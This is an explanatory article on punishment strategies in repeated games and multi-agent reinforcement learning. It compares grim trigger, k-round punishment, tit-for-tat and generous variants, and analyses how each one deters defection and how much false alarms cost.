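# Forgiving punishment and randomised punishers in multi-agent learning

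## Cooperation, punishment and exploitation in repeated games

In game theory, a punisher is an agent that cooperates while its counterpart appears to cooperate, and otherwise acts to make defection worse for the counterpart than cooperation. Two well-known examples are grim trigger, which never cooperates again after detecting one defection, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's last move. Researchers in multi-agent learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, now train neural networks to play similar roles. Their designs have to avoid two problems, since a counterpart can exploit an agent that never punishes, and an agent that punishes too readily or for too long can destroy cooperation that both sides prefer.

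### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The following payoffs are those used in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that matches game theory concepts to reinforcement learning concepts. The agent's own payoff is listed first.

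| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard labels for these payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives each player more than taking turns exploiting each other (here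 6 rather than 5 over two rounds).

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. A strategy now specifies what to do after every possible history of play. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, so a payoff t rounds away is multiplied by $\delta^t$. Unbroken cooperation is then worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to each player, or 7.5 when δ is 0.6, and a player who defects risks losing that stream of payoffs. With these payoffs, two players using grim trigger keep each other cooperating whenever δ is at least 1/2. Cooperation requires memory, because players who ignore the history can only repeat an equilibrium of the single round, which here means always defecting.

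Repetition alone does not determine how to play, though. The folk theorem, a family of theorems, establishes that patient enough players can sustain in equilibrium almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the running example that minimum is 1, so the equilibrium payoffs include 3 for each player, but also lopsided outcomes such as 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that players still have to select one of these many equilibria, and that a small change in conditions can tip a population from total cooperation to total defection. A designer learns from the folk theorem that some threat will sustain the payoffs it wants within these limits, but very little about which threat to build.

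### From single moves to whole policies

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is labelled as either cooperation or defection. Few real interactions have such clear labels, and the usual richer model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the players' actions, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the special case with a single state.

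A small example is the game Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) used in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players move about a five-by-five board on which coins of two colours appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is of the other player's colour, that other player loses 2. The total score is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour, but each is tempted to take them all. Cooperation in this game is a property of a player's policy, the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, rather than of a single move such as a step to the left. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named games of this kind "sequential social dilemmas" in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and wrote that cooperativeness "applies to policies, not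 elementary actions". Copying another player's step to the left therefore reciprocates neither cooperation nor defection, so tit-for-tat has no direct translation to these games, as Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) observed in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

The four payoffs survive the move to stochastic games in a different form. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, take a more cooperative policy $\pi^C$ and a less cooperative one $\pi^D$, and compute the long-run discounted payoff $V_1$ that the first player expects from a state s under each pairing:

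$$R(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s),\quad P(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s),\quad S(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s),\quad T(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s).$$

If these numbers satisfy the prisoner's dilemma inequalities from at least one state, the game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, cooperation also comes in degrees. Wang and colleagues blend the two policies with a weight between 0 and 1, and warn that the weights only rank the results, so a policy with weight 0.6 is more cooperative than one with weight 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. A punisher therefore has to infer whether the counterpart has defected at all from a stretch of behaviour, which it may see only in part.

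### The parts of a punisher

Example 5.1.1 of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a general scheme for such agents. This research agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, is about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. In the scheme, two agents, or the people who oversee them, can simulate the environment and bargain over which policies to deploy. The result has four parts.

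The first is a welfare function w, a formula that scores an outcome for both parties together, which they agree to maximise. Clifton lists four candidates from bargaining theory. The utilitarian function adds the two parties' values. The other three use a disagreement point, which is how well each party expects to do outside the agreement. The Nash function multiplies the parties' gains over that point, the egalitarian function takes the smaller gain, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky function keeps the gains in proportion to the largest gain each party could have hoped for. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, all four select mutual cooperation. In asymmetric games they can select different outcomes, so two well-meaning agents with different welfare functions might each mistake the other's cooperation for defection.

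The cooperative policies are the pair $(\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C)$ that maximises $w$. A switching rule then tests everything the agent has observed so far and returns 1 for "switch to punishment" or 0 for "stay". Clifton gives three examples.

- Switch when the counterpart's action differs from the one that its cooperative policy prescribes, $a_2^t \neq \pi_2^C(o_2^t)$, where $o_2^t$ is what the counterpart observed at time t. Clifton refers to Lerer and Peysakhovich for this rule, but their own agent is more lenient. It estimates how much the counterpart gained by departing from the prescribed action, and switches only when the running total crosses a threshold. The strict comparison of actions belongs to the grim-trigger agent that they built as a baseline.
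- Switch when the agent's own reward, averaged over all rounds so far, falls more than a margin κ below what mutual cooperation should yield. The margin can change as the game goes on. The source is Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, a companion work by the same pair. In their Fishery game two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and young fish, worth 1, swim across and mature into fish worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone. Neither agent can see the far shore, so each has only its own catch to go by.
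- Switch when a trained model puts the probability that the counterpart is cooperating below a cut-off. Here Clifton draws on Wang and colleagues, who trained a recurrent neural network on recorded play by policies of known cooperativeness. Their agent does not flip between two modes, however; it adopts a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detects.

These rules fail in different ways. Comparing actions counts a harmless deviation as defection. A test on rewards can flag bad luck as defection, and it is slow to detect a defector that causes rare but large losses. A trained detector depends on similar behaviour having appeared in its training data.

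The last part is the punishment policy, which is what the agent does once the rule has fired. Clifton's extreme case is the minimax punisher, which picks the policy that leaves the counterpart with the lowest possible best payoff:

$$\pi_1^{D,\mathrm{minimax}}=\arg\min_{\pi_1}\max_{\pi_2}V_2(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

### Four settings of forgiveness

A designer can make a punisher of this kind more or less forgiving in four places.

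| Setting | Forgiving end | Unforgiving end |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Repeated or costly deviations | One deviation of any kind |
| Severity | A slightly less cooperative policy | The minimax policy |
| Duration | One round | For ever |
| Probability of punishing | Most detected defections pass | Every detected defection brings punishment |

The switching rule determines how much evidence of defection an agent needs before it punishes. Peysakhovich and Lerer set their threshold between the reward an agent expects from mutual cooperation and the reward it expects from cooperating with a defector, and a slack parameter α moves it towards the lower of the two. More slack makes the agent less likely to punish a counterpart that was cooperating, but more likely to leave a defector unpunished. The punishment policy determines the severity, duration and probability of punishment, which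 trade off against one another. A milder punishment has to last longer to cancel the same gain from defecting, and one that follows only half of all defections has to impose twice the loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich use this trade-off to set the duration. Their agent calculates how many rounds of punishment would make the counterpart lose more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation after those rounds.

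Grim trigger specifies that punishment lasts forever but not how severe it is, while minimax punishment specifies maximum severity but not duration. Clifton combines the two in an agent that commits to minimising its counterpart's payoff after a defection, and calls this the generalisation of grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two are equally severe because defecting is both the ordinary selfish move and the harshest punishment available, holding the counterpart to a payoff of 1.

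Suppose the agent also had a third move that gave it a payoff of −1 and the counterpart −2, whatever the counterpart did. Textbook grim trigger would go back to plain defection, leaving both sides with 1 per round. The minimax punisher would use the new move, even though this would lower its own payoff. An agent could also punish severely but briefly by using the move for a single round and then forgiving. Manea (2016) notes more generally in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that holding a deviator to its minimum payoff may require the punishers to suffer too, so they need an incentive to carry out the punishment.

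### Exploitability when the game is not zero-sum

The usual measure of an agent's weakness, exploitability, comes from zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is how far the agent's payoff falls below the value of the game when the counterpart plays a best response, the policy that earns the counterpart the most against that agent. Garrido-Merchán shows that finding a best response to a fixed policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, provided that the state includes whatever the punisher remembers.

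*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) predicts in passing that agents trained in zero-sum games will be harder to exploit than agents from positive-sum settings, which may have learned to cooperate in a way that others can abuse. Outside zero-sum games, the exploiter's gain can also differ from the victim's loss. For example, an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives a defector 2 extra points per round (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 itself.

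Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average, over all players, of what each could gain by deviating alone. This average is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, so a pair of agents that always defect gets a perfect score in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. That makes it a poor guide to whether a cooperator is well designed. For general-sum games, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports the agent's own payoff against a best response, with ties broken in the agent's favour. Lerer and Peysakhovich use two scores. "Safety" is the agent's payoff against a defector minus its payoff under mutual defection, and "IncentC" is how much more the counterpart earns by cooperating than by defecting. In the running example, unconditional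 cooperation scores −1 per round on Safety and −2 on IncentC. Both scores assume a counterpart that simply cooperates or simply defects, so neither would detect an exploiter that times its defections to suit a particular punisher. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also let a learning agent search for ways to cheat.

For punishers, the quantity of interest is how much a best-responding counterpart can gain at the agent's expense by not cooperating. The gain is

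$$\max_{\pi_2}V_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)-V_2(\pi_1,\pi_2^C),$$

and the agent's loss, $V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^C)-V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)$, needs separate accounting, with $\pi_2^*$ the best response. A large loss need not mean exploitation. When δ is 0.6, a counterpart that always defects against grim trigger gets 6.5 instead of the 7.5 that cooperation would have brought, so it has cheated itself. The grim-trigger agent drops from 7.5 to 1.5 all the same.

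### Mixed strategies and Clifton's proposal

A pure strategy is a complete plan that involves no randomness. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The classic example of a game that calls for mixing is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can beat any predictable choice, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half.

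An agent using a mixed strategy over punishers draws one punisher at random before play begins, keeps the draw hidden, and follows that punisher throughout. In the fourth setting of forgiveness, by contrast, a single punisher decides at random after each defection whether to retaliate. Because the hidden draw is made only once, the first punishment gives the counterpart evidence about all the later ones, which it would not do if the agent tossed a fresh coin each time.

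Clifton suggests mixing because of doubts about grim trigger. Clifton notes that two agents that both deploy grim trigger are in equilibrium if each can see the other's observations and actions, and so detect defections with certainty. They must also be patient enough, which the agenda leaves implicit. But Clifton calls grim trigger "intuitively an extremely dangerous strategy for promoting cooperation" and adds that it does poorly in empirical studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, citing Axelrod and Hamilton's tournament paper, *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). Clifton's alternative, given in one sentence, is to train more forgiving punishment policies, like tit-for-tat, and play a mixed strategy when choosing which to deploy, to reduce exploitability. Clifton offers this as "one possibility", without a proof or an experiment, and does not specify which punishers to mix or with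 what probabilities.

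## How grim trigger deters defection and what its errors cost

Clifton worries about what happens under grim trigger when cooperation breaks down. As long as both players detect defections correctly, grim trigger is a very good punisher, and in the prisoner's dilemma no other rule deters defection more strongly.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose two players both use grim trigger and have cooperated so far. A player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, because its counterpart will never cooperate again and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. Cooperating is at least as good when

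$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67; at δ = 0.5, both are worth 6.0. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that an experiment that finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

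No other threat could lower the threshold. A defector collects T before anyone can react, and by defecting in every later round it can secure at least P each time. Defecting against a cooperating player is therefore worth at least $T+\delta P/(1-\delta)$, and grim trigger limits the defector to exactly that amount. If δ is below 1/2, no punisher can make steady cooperation worthwhile.

The threat is also credible. Once each player expects the other to defect for ever, neither gains by cooperating alone, so both are willing to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain in equilibrium after every possible history, including those they would never produce.

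### The folk theorem and the harshest credible threat

The same reasoning applies beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a single-round equilibrium by returning to that equilibrium for the rest of the game after any deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 folk theorem also covers outcomes that are worse for some players than any single-round equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of outcomes that patient players can sustain as "essentially unrestricted".

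Garrido-Merchán's version of the theorem requires that every player observes every move, that the players share a public random signal, and that the possible payoffs vary in as many independent directions as there are players. How patient the players must be also depends on the outcome they are to sustain. In the lopsided outcome, one player averages 4.3 and the other 1.01. If the shared signal picks each round's moves, the disadvantaged player can gain 2 by defecting in a round of mutual cooperation and risks losing only 0.01 per round afterwards, so it needs a δ of about 0.995 to keep following the signal. With that much patience, grim trigger enforces the unfair outcome as firmly as the fair one.

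Some games allow harsher punishments than a return to the one-shot equilibrium. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) showed which punishments to threaten when strategies don't involve randomisation. For each player there is a worst subgame perfect equilibrium, and the threat of moving to it after any deviation by that player can support every course of play that any subgame perfect equilibrium can support, because a harsher threat deters everything that a milder one does. Abreu calls the collection of these worst equilibria an optimal penal code. The punishment is the same for small and large offences, so there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". The threat of restarting the punishment can deter a player from resisting it.

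Abreu's theorem strongly supports grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. Permanent mutual defection already holds a player to the minimum of 1 per round, so grim trigger is itself an optimal penal code. In other games, the theorem still favours the harshest credible punishment, but that punishment need not be permanent. Suppose each player also had the destructive move described earlier, which gives its user −1 and the other player −2. One round of it, followed by a return to cooperation, would lower a defector's payoff by 5 in the next round for a gain of 2 now. This would deter defection at any δ of 0.4 or more, whereas plain grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.5.

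If detection is perfect, two grim-trigger players that never defect never punish each other, and each gets 3 per round however severe the threatened punishment is. A designer who could count on perfect detection would therefore have no reason to choose a milder punishment.

### Grim trigger as an equilibrium between learners

Grim trigger is also a best reply to itself when players learn their strategies by reinforcement learning, at least in theory. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied two players that remember only the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so there are sixteen deterministic strategies. Grim trigger is the one that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. The players take turns learning the best strategy against the other's current one. Usui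 and Ueda tested whether each of the sixteen strategies is the best reply to itself after every possible previous round by solving the equations for the long-run value of each action.

Only three strategies passed. Always defecting passes at any discount factor, and grim trigger passes when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), the threshold derived above. The third is win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. It requires both T + P < 2R and a δ above (T − R)/(R − P). In the running example T + P equals 2R, so win-stay lose-shift fails and grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy that can pass.

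Tit-for-tat fails because the test includes situations that two cooperators would never reach. Once one player has defected while the other cooperated, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and either would do better in the long run by not retaliating. A follow-up paper, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma game* (Ueda, 2021), proved that the equilibria found for one-round memory remain equilibria when both players can learn strategies with longer memories, so neither player can gain by remembering more.

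Both results assume that each player sees the other's moves perfectly. Even then, an equilibrium between learners can be hard to learn. Usui and Ueda also ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, against a fixed grim-trigger opponent. With δ at 0.9, the learner arrived at grim trigger, as the theory predicts. But several of its value estimates remained far from correct, because its first experimental defection made the opponent defect permanently and it never saw mutual cooperation again. With δ at 0.2, the theory predicts constant defection, but the learner still arrived at grim trigger.

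### The price of a false alarm

Now suppose that both players mean to cooperate throughout, but that in each round there is a probability ε that one of their switching rules fires by mistake, after which both defect for ever. Let V be the total value of a cooperative relationship that is still intact. A player gets R now, and then either the relationship continues or it gets P in every remaining round:

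$$V=R+\delta\left[(1-\varepsilon)V+\varepsilon\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}\right].$$

Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − δ, which converts a discounted total into an average per round, gives

$$(1-\delta)V=\frac{(1-\delta)R+\delta\varepsilon P}{1-\delta+\delta\varepsilon}.$$

With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.0399/0.0199, or about 2.0. Without errors it would be 3. A one per cent chance of a false alarm in each round thus destroys about half of what cooperation adds to mutual defection. (The formula ignores the one round in which the first player has started punishing and the other is still cooperating, which makes little difference over a long game.)

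The average payoffs for other values, with R = 3 and P = 1, are as follows.

| Discount factor δ | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| 0.99 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 1.34 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.04 |

False alarms hurt patient players the most. For any fixed ε above zero, the average payoff falls towards P as δ approaches 1, because a patient player cares mostly about the distant future, and by then a false alarm has almost certainly happened. This is a problem for grim trigger because its threat also depends on players being patient.

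Meanwhile the threat itself hardly weakens. A defector has slightly less to lose if cooperation might end by accident anyway, and the deterrence condition becomes

$$\delta(1-\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

An ε of 0.01 raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.505, so two grim-trigger agents can remain in equilibrium while losing half the gains from cooperation. A designer who checks only for equilibrium will miss this loss.

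Harsher punishments make errors do more damage. Suppose one agent plays the destructive move forever after an alarm, as a minimax punisher would, and only this agent's alarms misfire. With the same δ and ε, the punisher averages 1.01 per round and its innocent counterpart averages 0.51, which is less than the counterpart would have earned if the two had never tried to cooperate.

### Why learned policies set off alarms

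Garrido-Merchán notes that when players see only a noisy signal of each other's moves, any punishment rule must sometimes punish an innocent partner, and the designer has to weigh deterrence against that harm. Two computer programs can have this problem even if they exchange moves without error, because learned policies create noise of their own.

Some accidental defections come from exploration. A learning agent has to try actions that don't currently look best, and it often does so by acting at random in a small fixed share of rounds. Garrido-Merchán equates this with what game theorists call trembles, small probabilities that a player makes any given move by mistake. If an agent acts at random in 5 per cent of rounds and half of those random moves are defections, a grim-trigger opponent will meet the first random defection after 40 rounds on average.

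A designer can switch exploration off after training, but approximation error remains, because neural networks learn both the cooperative policy and the agent's model of a cooperative counterpart imperfectly. Even if the model matches a cooperative counterpart on 99.9 per cent of moves, and the mismatches are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one mismatch in 1,000 steps. Under a rule that compares individual moves, one mismatch is enough to trigger punishment.

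Even two perfectly trained agents can disagree, because there is often more than one way to cooperate. In Coins, a player whose own coin lies two squares to the left and two squares up can reach it by six equally short routes. If the agent expects one route and its counterpart takes another, a strict comparison of moves (the rule in Lerer and Peysakhovich's grim-trigger baseline) counts a defection where there was none. Garrido-Merchán describes the underlying problem, which is that planning for a team as if it were a single decision-maker gives the right value for the team but doesn't determine which of several equally good joint actions each member will pick when acting alone. These errors do not behave like the constant ε in the formula, because two agents trained separately might favour different routes in every game, and the first false alarm would then come within a few moves.

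### FRIEDMAN in Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known empirical evidence on grim trigger comes from the computer tournament in Axelrod's (1980) *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the 14 entries, submitted mainly by experts in game theory, played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. James Friedman submitted grim trigger as FRIEDMAN. It came seventh of fifteen, counting the random program, in the reported order, which Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reproduces.

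Clifton's remark that grim trigger does poorly in such studies is only partly right. FRIEDMAN finished in the upper half. The top eight places all went to the "nice" rules, meaning rules that are never the first to defect, and the two that punished forever ranked lowest among them. FRIEDMAN was seventh, and Davis's entry, which cooperated for ten rounds and then played grim trigger, was eighth.

Even that ranking is uncertain, because the original code for the first tournament is lost and later programmers have had to rebuild the entries from written descriptions. In a rerun on Vincent Knight's blog *Un peu de math*, grim trigger came sixth and tit-for-tat, the original winner, came eighth. The second tournament is easier to check, because the code for its 63 entries survives. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies* records that Friedman entered grim trigger again. In *Reviving, reproducing,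 and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the original programs 25,000 times, and grim trigger was outside the top fifteen in both their ranking and Axelrod's. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, so different random numbers could easily have produced another winner in the original.

A tournament ranking measures how well a rule does on average against a particular group of opponents. In the second tournament, 75 per cent of all moves were cooperative, and many contestants had written their programs with tit-for-tat's earlier success in mind. When Knight and colleagues put the original programs into a field of 272, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, partly by exploiting weaker opponents, and the best original program came sixteenth.

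Tournaments are also a poor test of deterrence. Entrants fixed their programs in advance without knowing which opponents they would meet, so grim trigger's threat could influence a program only if its author had foreseen something like it. When a program defected once to test its opponent and then went back to cooperating, grim trigger deterred nothing and lost the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the match. This shows a weakness against opponents that do not anticipate punishment, but it is much less informative about opponents that learn or calculate their best response, which are the ones the equilibrium results describe.

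Axelrod's tournaments did not test false alarms either, since every program saw its opponent's moves correctly and no move went wrong by accident. Knight and colleagues added errors by flipping 1 per cent of moves at random. Cooperation in the second tournament's field fell from 75 to 65 per cent, many mid-ranking entries rose towards the top, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have built in error correction or forgiveness if the rules had included noise.

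## Tit-for-tat and other forgiving rules under error

Grim trigger loses so much to false alarms because its punishment never ends. A designer can shorten the punishment a lot before it stops deterring defection.

### Punishing for k rounds

Suppose that after an alarm both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again as if nothing had happened. With ε again the chance of a false alarm in each round of cooperation, the value V of an intact relationship now satisfies

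$$V=R+\delta\left[(1-\varepsilon)V+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}P+\delta^kV\right)\right].$$

The term $\delta^kV$ is what grim trigger lacks, namely the value of cooperating again once the k rounds are over. Solving for V and converting to an average per round gives

$$(1-\delta)V=\frac{(1-\delta)R+\delta\varepsilon(1-\delta^k)P}{1-\delta+\delta\varepsilon(1-\delta^k)}.$$

As k grows, $\delta^k$ vanishes and the formula turns into the one for grim trigger.

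A defector gains T − R once and then loses R − P in each of the k punishment rounds. Allowing for false alarms, which again weaken the threat slightly, k rounds deter defection when

$$\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^k\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{(R-P)-\varepsilon(T-P)}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an ε of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.02. One round of punishment is never enough, because it lowers the defector's future payoff by at most 2, while defecting gains 2 now. Two rounds are enough whenever δ is above about 0.63. The table gives the shortest punishment that deters defection and compares its average payoff with grim trigger's, for ε = 0.01.

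| Discount factor δ | Shortest k | Average with that k | Average with grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2.96 | 2.01 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 2.96 | 1.18 |

The choice between grim trigger and two-round punishment hardly matters for impatient players. With patient players, two-round punishment recovers nearly everything that grim trigger loses, because they spend only about 2 per cent of their rounds punishing each other, however long the game lasts. Punishing for longer than is needed to deter defection only lowers the average payoff, which at δ = 0.99 falls to 2.83 with ten rounds of punishment and to 2.23 with a hundred.

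This assumes that the switching rule detects every real defection. If it detects each one with probability d, the right-hand side becomes 1/(d − 2ε) in the running example. A rule that detects one defection in ten, with the same 1 per cent of false alarms, needs 14 rounds of punishment at δ = 0.99 and yields an average of 2.77. If it detects so few because it requires very strong evidence, and therefore raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 rounds, 11 rounds are enough and the average is 2.998. This is better than the two-round punisher, whose detector is triggered more easily. So a long punishment isn't necessarily worse than a short one. How much punishment lowers the average depends mostly on how much likelier an alarm is after defection than after cooperation.

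### Price wars without cheating

Economists reached the same formula by studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that each choose how much to produce without seeing the others' output. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand. The firms restrict output to keep the price high. If the price drops below an agreed trigger, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm's expected value in this model is the k-round formula above, with cartel profit as R, competitive profit as P, and the probability of a price below the trigger as ε.

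In Green and Porter's model of a cartel, no firm cheats in equilibrium, and every firm knows this. The firms can infer that a low price reflects weak demand, yet they start a price war anyway. Green and Porter argue that this is rational. While the others produce at the competitive level, a firm can do no better than to join them, and if low prices never triggered price wars, firms could overproduce without risk. Repeated price wars therefore do not show that the cartel has failed.

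Firms in this model can also cheat by small amounts, and overproducing a little makes a price war a little more likely. Green and Porter cite a companion result, for identical firms, that the best self-enforcing cartel doesn't aim for the full monopoly profit. The firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. This suggests that the policy pair that is most cooperative in theory may not be the best one for a designer of punishers to enforce.

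In the model, all firms must see the same price so that they start and end a price war together. Two agents that each run a private detector have no such common signal.

### What tit-for-tat gives up in deterrence

Tit-for-tat needs no shared signal and no count of rounds. It pays for this with weaker deterrence. Against grim trigger, a defector's best plan is to go on defecting. Against tit-for-tat, it can also defect once and cooperate in the next round, taking T and then S before mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as either plan when

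$$\delta\ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}\right\},$$

which is the larger of 2/3 and 1/2 in the running example. Grim trigger needs only the 1/2. At a δ of 0.6, a counterpart that defects in every other round earns 7.81 in total against tit-for-tat, more than the 7.5 it would get by cooperating.

Tit-for-tat can deter defection with a single round of retaliation, while one round of mutual defection cannot, because the offender has to cooperate while the tit-for-tat player defects to restore cooperation. The offender therefore gets 0 in that round instead of 1, a loss of 3 instead of 2 compared with mutual cooperation.

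When δ is at least 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits to Reinhard Selten (1975), also covers histories that would never occur if the players followed their strategies. After a single defection, retaliation starts the alternating exploitation described earlier, which gives the victim 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while ignoring the defection gives it 3 in every round. Retaliating is better only when δ is below 2/3, where tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. If the players are equally patient, and patient enough for the threat of retaliation to deter them, the victim would therefore rather not carry it out. At exactly 2/3 the victim is indifferent, but tit-for-tat still fails subgame perfection because after a mutual defection either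 player would gain by cooperating first.

A program that cannot revise its rule will retaliate even when doing so lowers its reward, so its threat deters defection. An agent that keeps learning might discover that it earns more reward by letting defections pass, and its threat would then no longer deter them.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Errors do more damage than the weaker deterrence does. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by accident in round 2.

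| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying round 2 | Defects, copying round 2 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

The alternation continues until another error, with each player averaging 2.5. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both players then cooperate, and if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect. Either pattern lasts until a further error sets off the alternation again.

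When errors are rare and equally likely for both players, the pair leaves each of these three patterns at the same rate. It always leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection for the alternation, and leaves the alternation for either of the other two with equal probability. In the long run it therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the others, so the average payoff is

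$$\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 2.5+\tfrac14\cdot 1=2.25.$$

This is what two players would get by tossing coins. Making errors rarer slows the approach to this long-run figure but doesn't change it. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of an error in each round, the first error comes after about 50 rounds. With δ at 0.99, the discounted average is 2.53, compared with about 1.7 for grim trigger at the same error rate.

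The two-round punishers would get 2.92 under those conditions. They punish for longer than tit-for-tat but still score much higher, because both keep track of when a punishment starts and ends. Tit-for-tat cannot mark a retaliation as deserved, so it treats each one as a new offence. The length of a punishment alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a rule forgives.

The pattern also depends on the order of moves. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, analysed the version of the game in which players take turns, where a single error between two tit-for-tat players leads straight to continuous mutual defection.

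### Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Game theorists have proposed several repairs to tit-for-tat, which differ in the errors they can handle. In a slip, a player means to cooperate but defects, and both players see the defection. In a misreading, a player cooperates but its counterpart records a defection, so the two disagree about what happened.

**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability g. The more generous it is, the sooner an echo of retaliation dies out, but too much generosity makes defection profitable. Against a very patient counterpart there are two limits. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation gains T − R and costs R − S with probability 1 − g, so it doesn't pay if g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Permanent defection earns gT + (1 − g)P per round, which is no more than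 R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). The most generous safe setting is the smaller of the two:

$$g=\min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}=\min\left\{\tfrac13,\tfrac12\right\}=\tfrac13.$$

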